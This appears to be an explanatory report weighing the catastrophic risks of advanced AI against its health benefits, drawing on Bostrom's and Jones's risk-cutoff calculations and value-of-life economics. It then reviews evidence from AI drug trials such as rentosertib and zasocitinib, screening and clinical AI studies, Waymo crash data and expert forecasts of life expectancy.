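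Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring it from every person on Earth may be too much, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, an omission Häggström calls shockingly elitist. He also fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculations as advice, while Bostrom can still say that he was only exploring one moral view.

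Bostrom had said much the same in the online discussion. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful to examine the components one at a time. He says that an analysis of the odds can help a patient facing surgery, even though the patient makes the final choice, and that a similar analysis can inform a decision about AI, whoever makes it. He also accepts that people may quote the paper misleadingly.

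He also argues that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on current services than on storing nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change. This is true, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. A government that cared even slightly about the people of the next century would have some objection to preventing their existence, whereas the person-affecting formula counts only the deaths of people now alive as a loss.

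Critics in the same discussion asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Under the undiscounted formula, a medieval king who believed that an alchemist had a 5% chance of producing an elixir of life and a 95% chance of destroying the world should have told him to proceed. By the same formula, every generation offered such a gamble should take it, and humanity would be very unlikely to survive many of them. That is a strong reason not to decide the matter by the person-affecting calculation alone, though the calculation still describes something that people now alive stand to gain.

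Consent would also address differences between people that the calculations cannot resolve. Among people with the same prospects after a launch, the cutoff ranges from 15% to more than 99%, depending on their age and discount rate. An analyst can choose a discount rate and average over the population, but the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to either.

### How far the result depends on the 1,400 years

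Another common objection is that Bostrom simply assumed the 1,400 years. He agrees that he picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and says that his fuller models do not depend on it. He is right when future years are discounted, since at 3% replacing 1,400 years with an endless life raises the cutoff only from 44% to 45%. People's remaining life expectancy before general AI arrives matters more. If lower mortality raised the average from 40 years to 80, the cutoff would drop to 28%.

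The calculation also assumes that everyone who survives gets the treatment. If it went only to the world's 3,000 richest people, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking.

Some possible outcomes are worse than death. One reader suggested that a small group could control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life were as bad as an ordinary life is good, and lasted 1,400 years, each percentage point of probability that it replaced extinction would subtract 14 expected years. Bostrom's formula omits this possibility because it gives every failure a value of zero. It also omits a more hopeful one that he does mention, that a superintelligence with harmful goals might not kill everyone. The acceptable chance of building one could then be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

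Most importantly, superintelligence might be harmless but fail to stop ageing in time for people now alive. Without discounting, this hardly weakens the argument. If rejuvenation has only a one-in-ten chance of working, and people otherwise live the usual 40 more years, a successful launch still gives them an average of 176 more years, and the cutoff is 77%. At a discount rate of 3%, the cutoff is 28% if rejuvenation has an even chance of working and 7% if it has a one-in-ten chance.

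## What studies of prices and wages say a life is worth

People often trade small risks of death against money or convenience, though they rarely have to choose between a longer life and a risk of extinction. Maastricht University's *Why the more we tackle ageing, the more it matters* gives bicycle helmets, carbon monoxide detectors, speeding, smoking and dangerous jobs as examples. Economists use these trades to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL), and can use the same estimates to put a monetary value on both the medicine AI might bring and the lives it might end.

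### From a wage to a year of life

Workers usually want extra pay for a dangerous job. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives an example in which workers require an extra $500 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident. Among 10,000 such workers, one more dies each year on average, and together they receive an extra 10,000 × $500 = $5 million, which is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Similarly, someone who pays $50 for a detector that lowers their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 behaves as if the VSL were at least $5 million, since they might have been willing to pay more.

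Murphy and Topel use a VSL of $6.3 million, in line with surveys of the research at the time. Jones divides a more recent VSL of $10 million by 40 remaining years to get $250,000 for a year of life. His 2025 paper puts yearly consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000, so a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of six. Dividing by 40 assumes that people don't discount future years. At a discount rate of 3%, 40 years are worth only as much as 23 years lived now, so a year lived now is worth about $430,000.

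Other published figures are further apart. *An Economic Evaluation of the War on Cancer* (Sun, Jena and colleagues, 2009) values a year gained by American cancer patients at about $82,000. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses $580,000, from a review of US government practice. Tomas Philipson co-wrote both papers. The table uses these values in the formula from Jones's working paper, with γ at 2 and consumption at $56,000.

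| Value of a life-year | In years of consumption | Cutoff, growth only | Cutoff, growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $82,000 | 1.5 | 14.5% | 36.9% |
| $250,000 | 4.5 | 6.3% | 30.2% |
| $430,000 | 7.7 | 3.9% | 28.2% |
| $580,000 | 10.4 | 3.0% | 27.5% |

As with richer societies earlier, the price of a year matters a great deal if AI brings only growth, but much less if it also halves mortality. (Adjusting the $82,000 for inflation would bring the first row a little closer to the others.)

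### What longer lives are worth

Murphy and Topel calculate the value of a year of life by adding what a person earns, the value of their free time, and the enjoyment they get from consumption and leisure beyond what these cost. A year is worth $373,000 for a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000. The value of a year falls by more than half by age 80. With later years discounted, a person's remaining life is worth about $7 million at age 30, $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70.

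On this basis, the rise in American life expectancy during the twentieth century was worth about $1.3 million to the average person alive in 2000. As a check, Murphy and Topel imagine offering a 30-year-old man $1 million to accept the life expectancy of 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter. They calculate that he would be nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing.

They also estimate that cutting deaths from every cause by 10% would be worth $18.5 trillion to present and future Americans, with future births discounted at 3.5% a year. A cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion. Neither figure is net of the cost of developing and providing the treatments, which can be large. The increase in life expectancy since 1970 was worth $95 trillion, but higher medical spending offset 36% of that. For women over 65, spending rose by more than the added years were worth.

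Philipson and colleagues get a much larger figure for cancer. They project that cancer will kill 30.7 million Americans between 2030 and 2064, who will lose 380 million life-years. In their main scenario, cancer deaths fall steadily to zero over the first ten years, which saves 339 million of those life-years. At $580,000 per life-year, the total is $197 trillion undiscounted, or about $125 trillion with a 4% discount rate and 2% inflation.

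Much of this comes from the value placed on a life-year. At the 2009 paper's $82,000 per life-year, the same 339 million years would be worth $28 trillion. Philipson and colleagues also value every year equally, whereas Murphy and Topel give less value to the late years that most cancer patients would gain. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity, a campaign group, used an earlier estimate of $180 trillion to call for a White House programme to cure cancer. Philipson and colleagues calculate a yearly return of 570% to 1,024% on research to find a cure, but they assume that $500 billion to $900 billion would be enough to find one, and nobody knows what a cure would cost or whether money alone could produce it.

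Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, apply Murphy and Topel's method to ageing itself, with a VSL of $11.5 million and an interest rate of 2%. They estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. About a fifth of each sum goes to people not yet born.

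They also compare ways of improving old age. The table gives the amounts that a 40-year-old would pay.

| Improvement | First extra year | Tenth | Thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life, health declines as now | $199,000 | $149,000 | $74,000 |
| Slower ageing, so longer and healthier life | $334,000 | $286,000 | $190,000 |
| Better health, same length of life (per extra healthy year) | $430,000 | $332,000 | – |

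Extra years in poor health are worth the least and lose their value fastest. A calculation that counts only years, such as the basic versions of Jones's and Bostrom's, would therefore overvalue medicine that keeps frail people alive and undervalue medicine that keeps people healthy.

### Why one cure raises the value of the next

A patient saved from a heart attack may die of cancer a few years later, so a cure for either disease is worth more if the other is also curable. Suppose four diseases each cause a 0.25% yearly chance of death, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Curing the first adds 33 years, the second 67 and the third 200. Discounting future years at 1% a year reduces these gains to 7, 10 and 13 years, but each is still larger than the one before.

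Murphy and Topel find that the fall in American mortality between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further medical progress by 18%, partly because more people were alive to benefit. *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing* (Ashwin, Ellison and Scott, 2025) finds that the effect is strongest for ageing-related diseases. Each further percentage-point cut in these diseases is worth more than the last, while for other diseases the value stays flat or falls slightly. Ageing-related diseases damage health and shorten life at the same ages, so reducing them also makes the added years healthier.

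This is consistent with the falling values in the 40-year-old's table. Each extra year of life expectancy is worth less than the one before, but it also requires a larger cut in mortality. If AI helped with many diseases at once, the benefit would be greater than the sum of the benefits of curing each one separately.

### The same prices applied to the risk

Murphy and Topel suggest that an extra $100 billion for cancer research would be worthwhile if it had a one-in-five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1%, a gain they value at $500 billion. If the research failed, the country would lose only money. A dangerous AI could also kill people, and the same method can put a dollar value on those lives.

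At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person (1% × $10 million). As Jones points out in his 2025 paper, that is more than annual American GDP per head, about $85,000. He uses this value to work out how much the United States should spend on making AI safer if AI is coming anyway. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, safety work could remove at most half of it, and spending one year's entire GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The calculation counts only the lives of people now alive.

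Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, so he tries ten million combinations of assumptions. The best level of safety spending averages 8.1% of GDP across them. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of cases and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk is small or hard to reduce. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while people limited their activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

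As in Jones's AI model, a high value of life also raises the value of the years that medicine would add. By Scott and colleagues' figures, slower ageing that added ten years to a 40-year-old's life would raise the value of that life by about $3.1 million, from $11.5 million to $14.6 million. The risk cutoff is then 1 − 11.5/14.6, or about 21%. If the VSL were half as large, both values would halve and the cutoff would stay the same.

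### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, makes a similar comparison for science as a whole. Clancy asks whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year, which would delay both its benefits and the danger that new biology will let small groups engineer deadly viruses.

A simple version involves a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. Let d be the yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic once the danger begins. Without the pause, the child faces one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. Because discoveries take decades to spread, only the grandchild benefits. Higher income adds 0.125% to the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing and better health adds 0.261%. The costs and benefits are equal when

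d = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 = 0.19%

Two-thirds of the benefit comes from health. Clancy values a year of life at two years of income. At Jones's value of six years, the income gain would be worth a third as many years of life, the health gain would not change, and the break-even risk would be 0.15%.

Clancy's full models cover the whole population. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to reach the average person and, because the world may change unpredictably, gives each year 2% less weight than the one before. The break-even risk is 0.15% a year in the simpler model and 0.13% in one with more realistic health gains. Clancy compares these with predictions from a tournament in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The superforecasters' predictions imply an additional risk of about 0.002% a year, and the biosecurity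 specialists' about 0.04%. Both are well below the break-even level, so faster science is worth the danger if pandemics kill many people but humanity survives.

The answer is less clear for extinction. The superforecasters' estimates imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 625,000, and the specialists' imply about 1 in 4,375. With the more realistic health model, the specialists' figure supports a pause if humanity's long-term future is worth more than 95 years of the world's present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

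Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimate for three reasons. Participants who best predicted what others would say tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI were also more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one. This is thin evidence for choosing between forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 140, although the specialists' forecast is also weak because it comes from only 14 people.

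Clancy thinks the superforecasters have a three-in-four chance of being right. Giving the specialists the remaining quarter of the weight raises the average extinction risk to about 1 in 17,000, which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Clancy estimates only about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, but accepts that this does not settle the question, because the losses in those cases could be enormous.

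The analysis excludes dangers from AI itself because companies outside academic science drive most AI progress. Its case for faster science therefore does not apply to an AI with a several per cent chance of causing human extinction.

### From small risks to large ones

If a price based on risks such as 1 in 10,000 is scaled up to a risk of one in four, the result is more than people have. The next table uses Jones's original settings, with γ at 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption. It shows the permanent cut in consumption a person would accept to avoid a one-time risk of death, and the permanent rise they would need to take that risk.

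| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Cut accepted to avoid the risk | Rise needed to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 25% | 150% | 60% | No amount is enough |

The studies support only the top row. The other rows depend on the shape of Jones's formula, and a different formula could fit the same wages but give very different answers for large risks. The studies also cover workers who expect their families and everyone else to live on if they die, so they don't measure what people would pay to prevent the end of humanity.

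Very long lives pose a similar problem, because no market price shows what someone would give up for a third century of life. The largest gain in Scott and colleagues' tables is 30 years, and even that comes from a model fitted to today's lifespans.

A single VSL may not even fit everyone alive today. Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018), in *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life*, calculate that severe illness can greatly increase what people would pay to live longer, and that treatment can be worth up to five times as much as prevention that extends life equally. If so, a year that AI-enabled medicine gives to a dying patient may be worth more than a year that a catastrophe takes from a healthy person, though Jones's model assigns them the same value.

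### Rich and poor

Richer people can pay more for safety, so a VSL based on what people pay gives less weight to the lives of the poor. By Clancy's figures, the world's average income in 2019 was about a quarter of America's. In Jones's formula with γ set to 2, a year of life at that income provides about half the wellbeing of a year at the American average, but has only about 1/28 of the monetary value. A worldwide total of willingness to pay would therefore mainly reflect the preferences of people in rich countries, although extinction would kill everyone.

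The formula gives life a negative value for people who consume less than a seventh as much as Americans, which implies that they would be better off dead. That is absurd, so a formula fitted to American wages cannot hold for the whole world.

Philipson and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every American life-year the same value, whatever the person's income. Clancy avoids it among people alive at the same time by assuming they all have the same income. Richer future generations still count for more in Clancy's model, but the discount rate is high enough to outweigh this. Scott and colleagues warn that if treatments for ageing are expensive, many people may not get them, and much of the estimated value will then be lost.

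### Lives, life-years and QALYs

The choice of unit can also change which programme looks best. The example below compares three programmes using Scott and colleagues' figures for remaining life. In those figures, an 80-year-old has 8.4 years left, 4.8 of them healthy, and a 20-year-old has 59 years left, 48.8 of them healthy. The example uses healthy years to approximate quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs).

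| Programme | Lives saved | Life-years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 1,000 deaths at age 80 | **1,000** | 8,400 | 4,800 |
| Prevents 300 deaths at age 20 | 300 | **17,700** | 14,640 |
| Raises 100,000 people's health from 0.8 to 1 for a year | 0 | 0 | **20,000** |

Each programme comes first on one measure. The third programme has a benefit only when measured in QALYs, but QALYs also put a lower value on extending the life of someone with a disability. That does not match how people value their own lives. Murphy and Topel quote advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency who found no published study in which people with chronic illnesses or physical limitations would pay less than other people to live longer.

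Counting years of life instead of lives also changes how ordinary deaths compare with extinction. In lives lost, a year's 63 million deaths are equivalent to a 0.77% chance of losing all 8.2 billion people. But most people who die are old, while the average living person has about 40 years left. If each death takes away 12.4 years of life, the average for American cancer deaths in Philipson and colleagues' projection, a year's deaths are equivalent to a 0.24% risk of extinction. The worldwide figure would be somewhat higher, because more people die young in poor countries.

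## What AI has so far done for health in trials and in use

The case for accepting risk in exchange for longer lives depends on AI preventing a great many deaths. Researchers have tested AI's effects on health in drug trials, screening programmes and clinics, but have seldom counted deaths. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of 18 November 2026.

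### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, typically a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it until they have a candidate, and test the candidate in animals and then in people. The table gives typical figures. The figures for the three trial phases come from FDA guidance that AIAIAI.FYI summarises, and the figure of three to five years for the first stage comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

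| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | Find a compound worth testing | 3–5 years | – |
| Phase 1, 20–100 people | Check safety and find a dose | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Look for benefits and side effects | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| Phase 3, 300–3,000 patients | Compare with a placebo or another treatment | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

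By these figures, only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Regulators then review the results. The whole process can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

AI could speed up the first stage of drug development or make the later stages more likely to succeed. Cutting the first stage to 18 months would bring each successful drug forward by 1.5 to 3.5 years, but the same share of candidates would fail. If better targets raised the phase 2 pass rate from a third to two-thirds, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Higher success rates would probably matter more than speed for a large fall in mortality.

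AI-discovered drugs have so far done better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau warns that the advantage may not last in later trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and most drugs pass it anyway. Raising the phase 1 pass rate from 70% to 90% would lift the overall success rate to only 7–9%.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the drug furthest along in development for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The disease scars the lungs and is most common in people over 60. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, whose doctors led the main trial. Until recently, the only approved drugs slowed the loss of lung function without restoring it.

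*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine developed the drug. Its PandaOmics software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, maps of how genes interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. Insilico's researchers limited the search to kinases, a large family of enzymes, that were new as targets and that a small molecule could block, and TNIK ranked first.

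A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose structure other scientists had already worked out. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. Further changes led to rentosertib, which the researchers tested in cells, mice and rats, and then in 78 healthy volunteers.

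AI did much of the searching and designing, while people set the constraints and ran the experiments. Earlier work had connected the target, TNIK, with processes that drive fibrosis, but nobody had studied it as a way to treat this disease. Going from target to candidate took about 18 months, at a direct cost of about $150,000 according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*.

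In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a few of them, including liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

The doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's account of the trial, reports that the 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 mL on average, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20.3 mL. A change of about 80 mL is usually considered large enough to matter to patients.

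This result is encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 11 to 186 mL on the highest dose, and from −116 to 76 mL on the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference between the groups of 119 mL, with an interval from just below zero to about 240 mL. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the gain over placebo statistically significant, but these intervals do not support that. The measurements were also noisy. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment.

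A rival to rentosertib has also shown an early gain like this. Fierce Biotech's *Taking on pharma giants, Endeavor links IPF drug to improved lung function* describes a 12-week trial of the rival drug in 41 patients. Lung capacity, as a percentage of the normal value for a person's age and size, rose by 1.9% with the drug and fell by 1.3% with the placebo.

Insilico then skipped phase 2b, a larger test that usually comes before phase 3 (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). The first phase 3 patient received the drug in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year, and the second is how long patients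 go before their disease gets worse. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

Even a complete cure would reduce total mortality only slightly. Ren and colleagues cite an American estimate of 6.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If the rate were the same worldwide and every case were fatal, the disease would cause about 560,000 deaths a year, just under 1% of all deaths. In Jones's formula, with γ = 2 and growth of 10%, a permanent 1% cut in mortality raises the risk cutoff from 4.9% to 5.4%. Halving mortality would take dozens of cures for more common diseases, or treatments that work on many diseases at once.

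### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the AI label

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to the drug maker Takeda for $4 billion. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

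Takeda also tested zasocitinib against deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold, who led the trial, thinks zasocitinib works better because it is more selective for TYK2 and blocks an inflammatory signal for longer.

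Whether zasocitinib counts as a success for AI depends on the definition. BioSpace calls the pill AI-designed, and in Dermatology Times a researcher credits AI with helping the designers predict which molecules would fit TYK2. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug", because the company found it in 2020.

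Tummino's caution seems right, because scientists already knew the target and the design relied heavily on physics simulations. But the head-to-head trial is good evidence that computational design can produce a better drug, not just produce one sooner. The trial provides little evidence about mortality, since psoriasis is rarely the direct cause of death.

### Other candidates and failures

An antibody for severe asthma, GB-0895, is also in phase 3. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make it bind more tightly to its target and last longer in the body, so patients need an injection only every six months. Two trials, each planned to enroll 786 people, should have results in late 2028 or early 2029.

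Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial. AIAIAI.FYI mentions one AI candidate that its developer dropped in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2a. Since two-thirds of all drugs fail in phase 2, a handful of failures or successes does not show whether AI performs badly or well. A company would need to take dozens of drugs through phase 2 before anyone could tell a pass rate of 50% from the usual 33%.

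### Screening and care

Software that helps doctors can reach patients as soon as a hospital installs it, unlike a new drug, so trials of it have produced clearer results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening in which AI scored the images and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that the number of readings fell by 44% with AI.

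Finding more cancers saves lives only if some of them would otherwise have been fatal and earlier treatment works. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better guide, since these are often aggressive. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, found 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests that radiologists can do far less reading without missing a larger number of dangerous cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and doing so would take many more years.

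In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the assistant. The two groups' patients did not clearly differ in how many said they felt better afterwards. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so detecting an effect on deaths would take a very large study.

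A trial in Taiwan found fewer deaths among hospital patients when AI alerted doctors to those at high risk. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin and colleagues (2024) used an AI system to read the heart tracings of almost 16,000 patients. For half of them, the system alerted doctors when a tracing suggested a high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The true relative reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

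The Taiwanese result is the most direct evidence that AI can prolong lives. The AI helped by drawing attention to patients who needed existing treatments. But these were hospital patients with a high short-term risk of dying, so the 17% fall in their death rate does not imply a similar fall in the general population.

### Driverless cars

AI could also prevent deaths outside medicine. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance on comparable roads.

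Waymo knows how far its cars have driven and has to report serious crashes, so the count for its own cars is probably reliable. The human rate is harder to estimate, because people do not report every minor injury crash and the comparison has to match the streets, times of day and weather in which Waymo operates. An error in the human rate could change the 82% figure considerably, but the rate would have to be overestimated more than fivefold to remove the advantage.

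The 270 million miles driven so far are too few to say much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three over that distance, and probably fewer on city streets. A fleet no safer than human drivers could have had none or six by chance alone.

The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and cut deaths by 82%, they would prevent about a million deaths a year, or 1.6% of all deaths worldwide. The share of life-years saved would be larger, because many of the people killed are young. But most road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, where driverless cars will probably arrive late.

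### What faster AI could shorten

Rentosertib's history shows which steps take the most time once a company has a drug to test. The table covers the period from the choice of target to the expected phase 3 results, but omits the animal tests and phase 1.

| Period | Length | Treatment for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 18 months | – |
| Phase 2a, June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months | 12 weeks |
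| Between the trials, August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months | – |
| Phase 3, September 2026 to October 2029 | 37 months | 52 weeks |

The last three periods add up to 76 months, but treating a patient takes only 64 weeks across the two trials, about 15 months. Recruiting patients, analysing results, raising money and getting permission take up most of the rest. Enrolling 71 people in phase 2a took nine months. Phase 3 needs more than four times as many people, and its dates suggest that enrolment will take about two years.

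AI could shorten parts of the trial process by searching medical records for suitable patients, choosing hospitals, preparing applications and analysing data. There is little sign of that so far in rentosertib's development. McTiernan says Insilico also used AI to predict trial outcomes, yet the gap between phase 2a and phase 3 was longer than the time taken to find the drug. Insilico saved time by skipping phase 2b, but it could have done that without AI, and it means risking a large trial on results from 18 patients at the chosen dose.

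Other delays depend on how fast the disease progresses. Measuring a year's decline in lung capacity takes a year. Doctors could wait less if an early change in the blood reliably predicted what would happen later. In phase 2a, patients with larger falls in COL1A1, a protein involved in scarring, tended to have larger gains in lung capacity. AI can find many such markers, but before relying on one, researchers must confirm in long trials that changing it helps patients.

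The problem is worst for treatments against ageing, whose main benefit might appear decades later. Researchers have built "ageing clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from their genes' activity, and Insilico used such clocks in choosing TNIK. But nobody has shown that a drug that lowers this estimated age makes people live longer.

A very powerful treatment would be easier to test. Suppose the people in a trial have a 1% chance of dying each year, and half of them receive the treatment. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in deaths requires about 300,000 person-years, such as 60,000 people for five years. If the treatment halved deaths, about 9,000 person-years would be enough, or 3,000 people for three years. Once the kind of medicine that Jones's model assumes existed, a trial could therefore show its benefit fairly quickly, if it worked soon after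 people took it.

Money and urgency can also speed up trials. In 2020, companies developed and tested COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. Governments paid for factories in advance, regulators reviewed results as they arrived, and the disease was so common that the trials soon had enough cases. Work on most other diseases lacks at least one of these advantages, but this case shows that many of the usual delays come from institutions and budgets, which a society could change without more powerful AI.

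### Trials of old systems

Trial results lag far behind the technology. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico had finished designing rentosertib before most of today's AI models existed. *AI Meets IPF* says that Insilico takes about 30 months from starting a project to testing a drug in people. A project begun with a 2026 model and run at rentosertib's pace would have phase 3 results around 2036.

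The drugs now in trials are weak evidence of how good a drug a much more capable AI could design. Such an AI might understand diseases well enough to avoid most phase 2 failures, which would improve success rates more than faster chemistry has. Present trials are better evidence of how long a good drug takes to reach patients. A superintelligence that designed a perfect drug would still need people to manufacture it, volunteers to test it and regulators to approve it, though regulators might accept much shorter trials if it could predict a drug's effects reliably enough.

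## What experts forecast for deaths and life expectancy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the most systematic forecasts of the health effects of much more capable AI, from a survey that ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, AI company staff, AI policy specialists and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The experts know about AI and the economy, but few are likely to be doctors or demographers.

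### The panel's forecasts

The panel gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. A related survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), describes the scenarios in full. Under slow progress, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. Automated researchers finish years of research in days, weeks or months, and create cancer cures tailored to the patient. Both scenarios describe what AI can do, so forecasters had to judge how quickly regulators, hospitals and patients would adopt it.

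| Median expert forecast | Latest figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress would therefore prevent about 1.15 million more deaths from the three infections each year than slow progress, or almost 2% of all deaths today. Superforecasters and the public expected a smaller difference. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would matter much in the near term, because they attributed most of these deaths to poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI might save lives by making poor countries richer. But the median expert expects rapid AI progress to do little for growth in developing countries, with growth staying close to 6% a year in 2050.

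Many forecasters expected life expectancy to rise more for rich Americans than for poor ones. Optimists thought AI would address the main causes of death in ways most Americans could use. Others pointed out that people already live longer in places such as Monaco and San Marino, so the United States could gain several years just by catching up.

The summary gives only medians for health, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagree. For economic growth, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 under rapid progress, but sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, the rate Jones assumes. Karger and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts were fairly close together overall but spread out under rapid progress. Disagreement about the long run was mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Experts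 may well disagree as much about health.

The forecasters expect little change in how satisfied people are with their lives. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. If they are right, most of the gain in wellbeing would come from people living longer.

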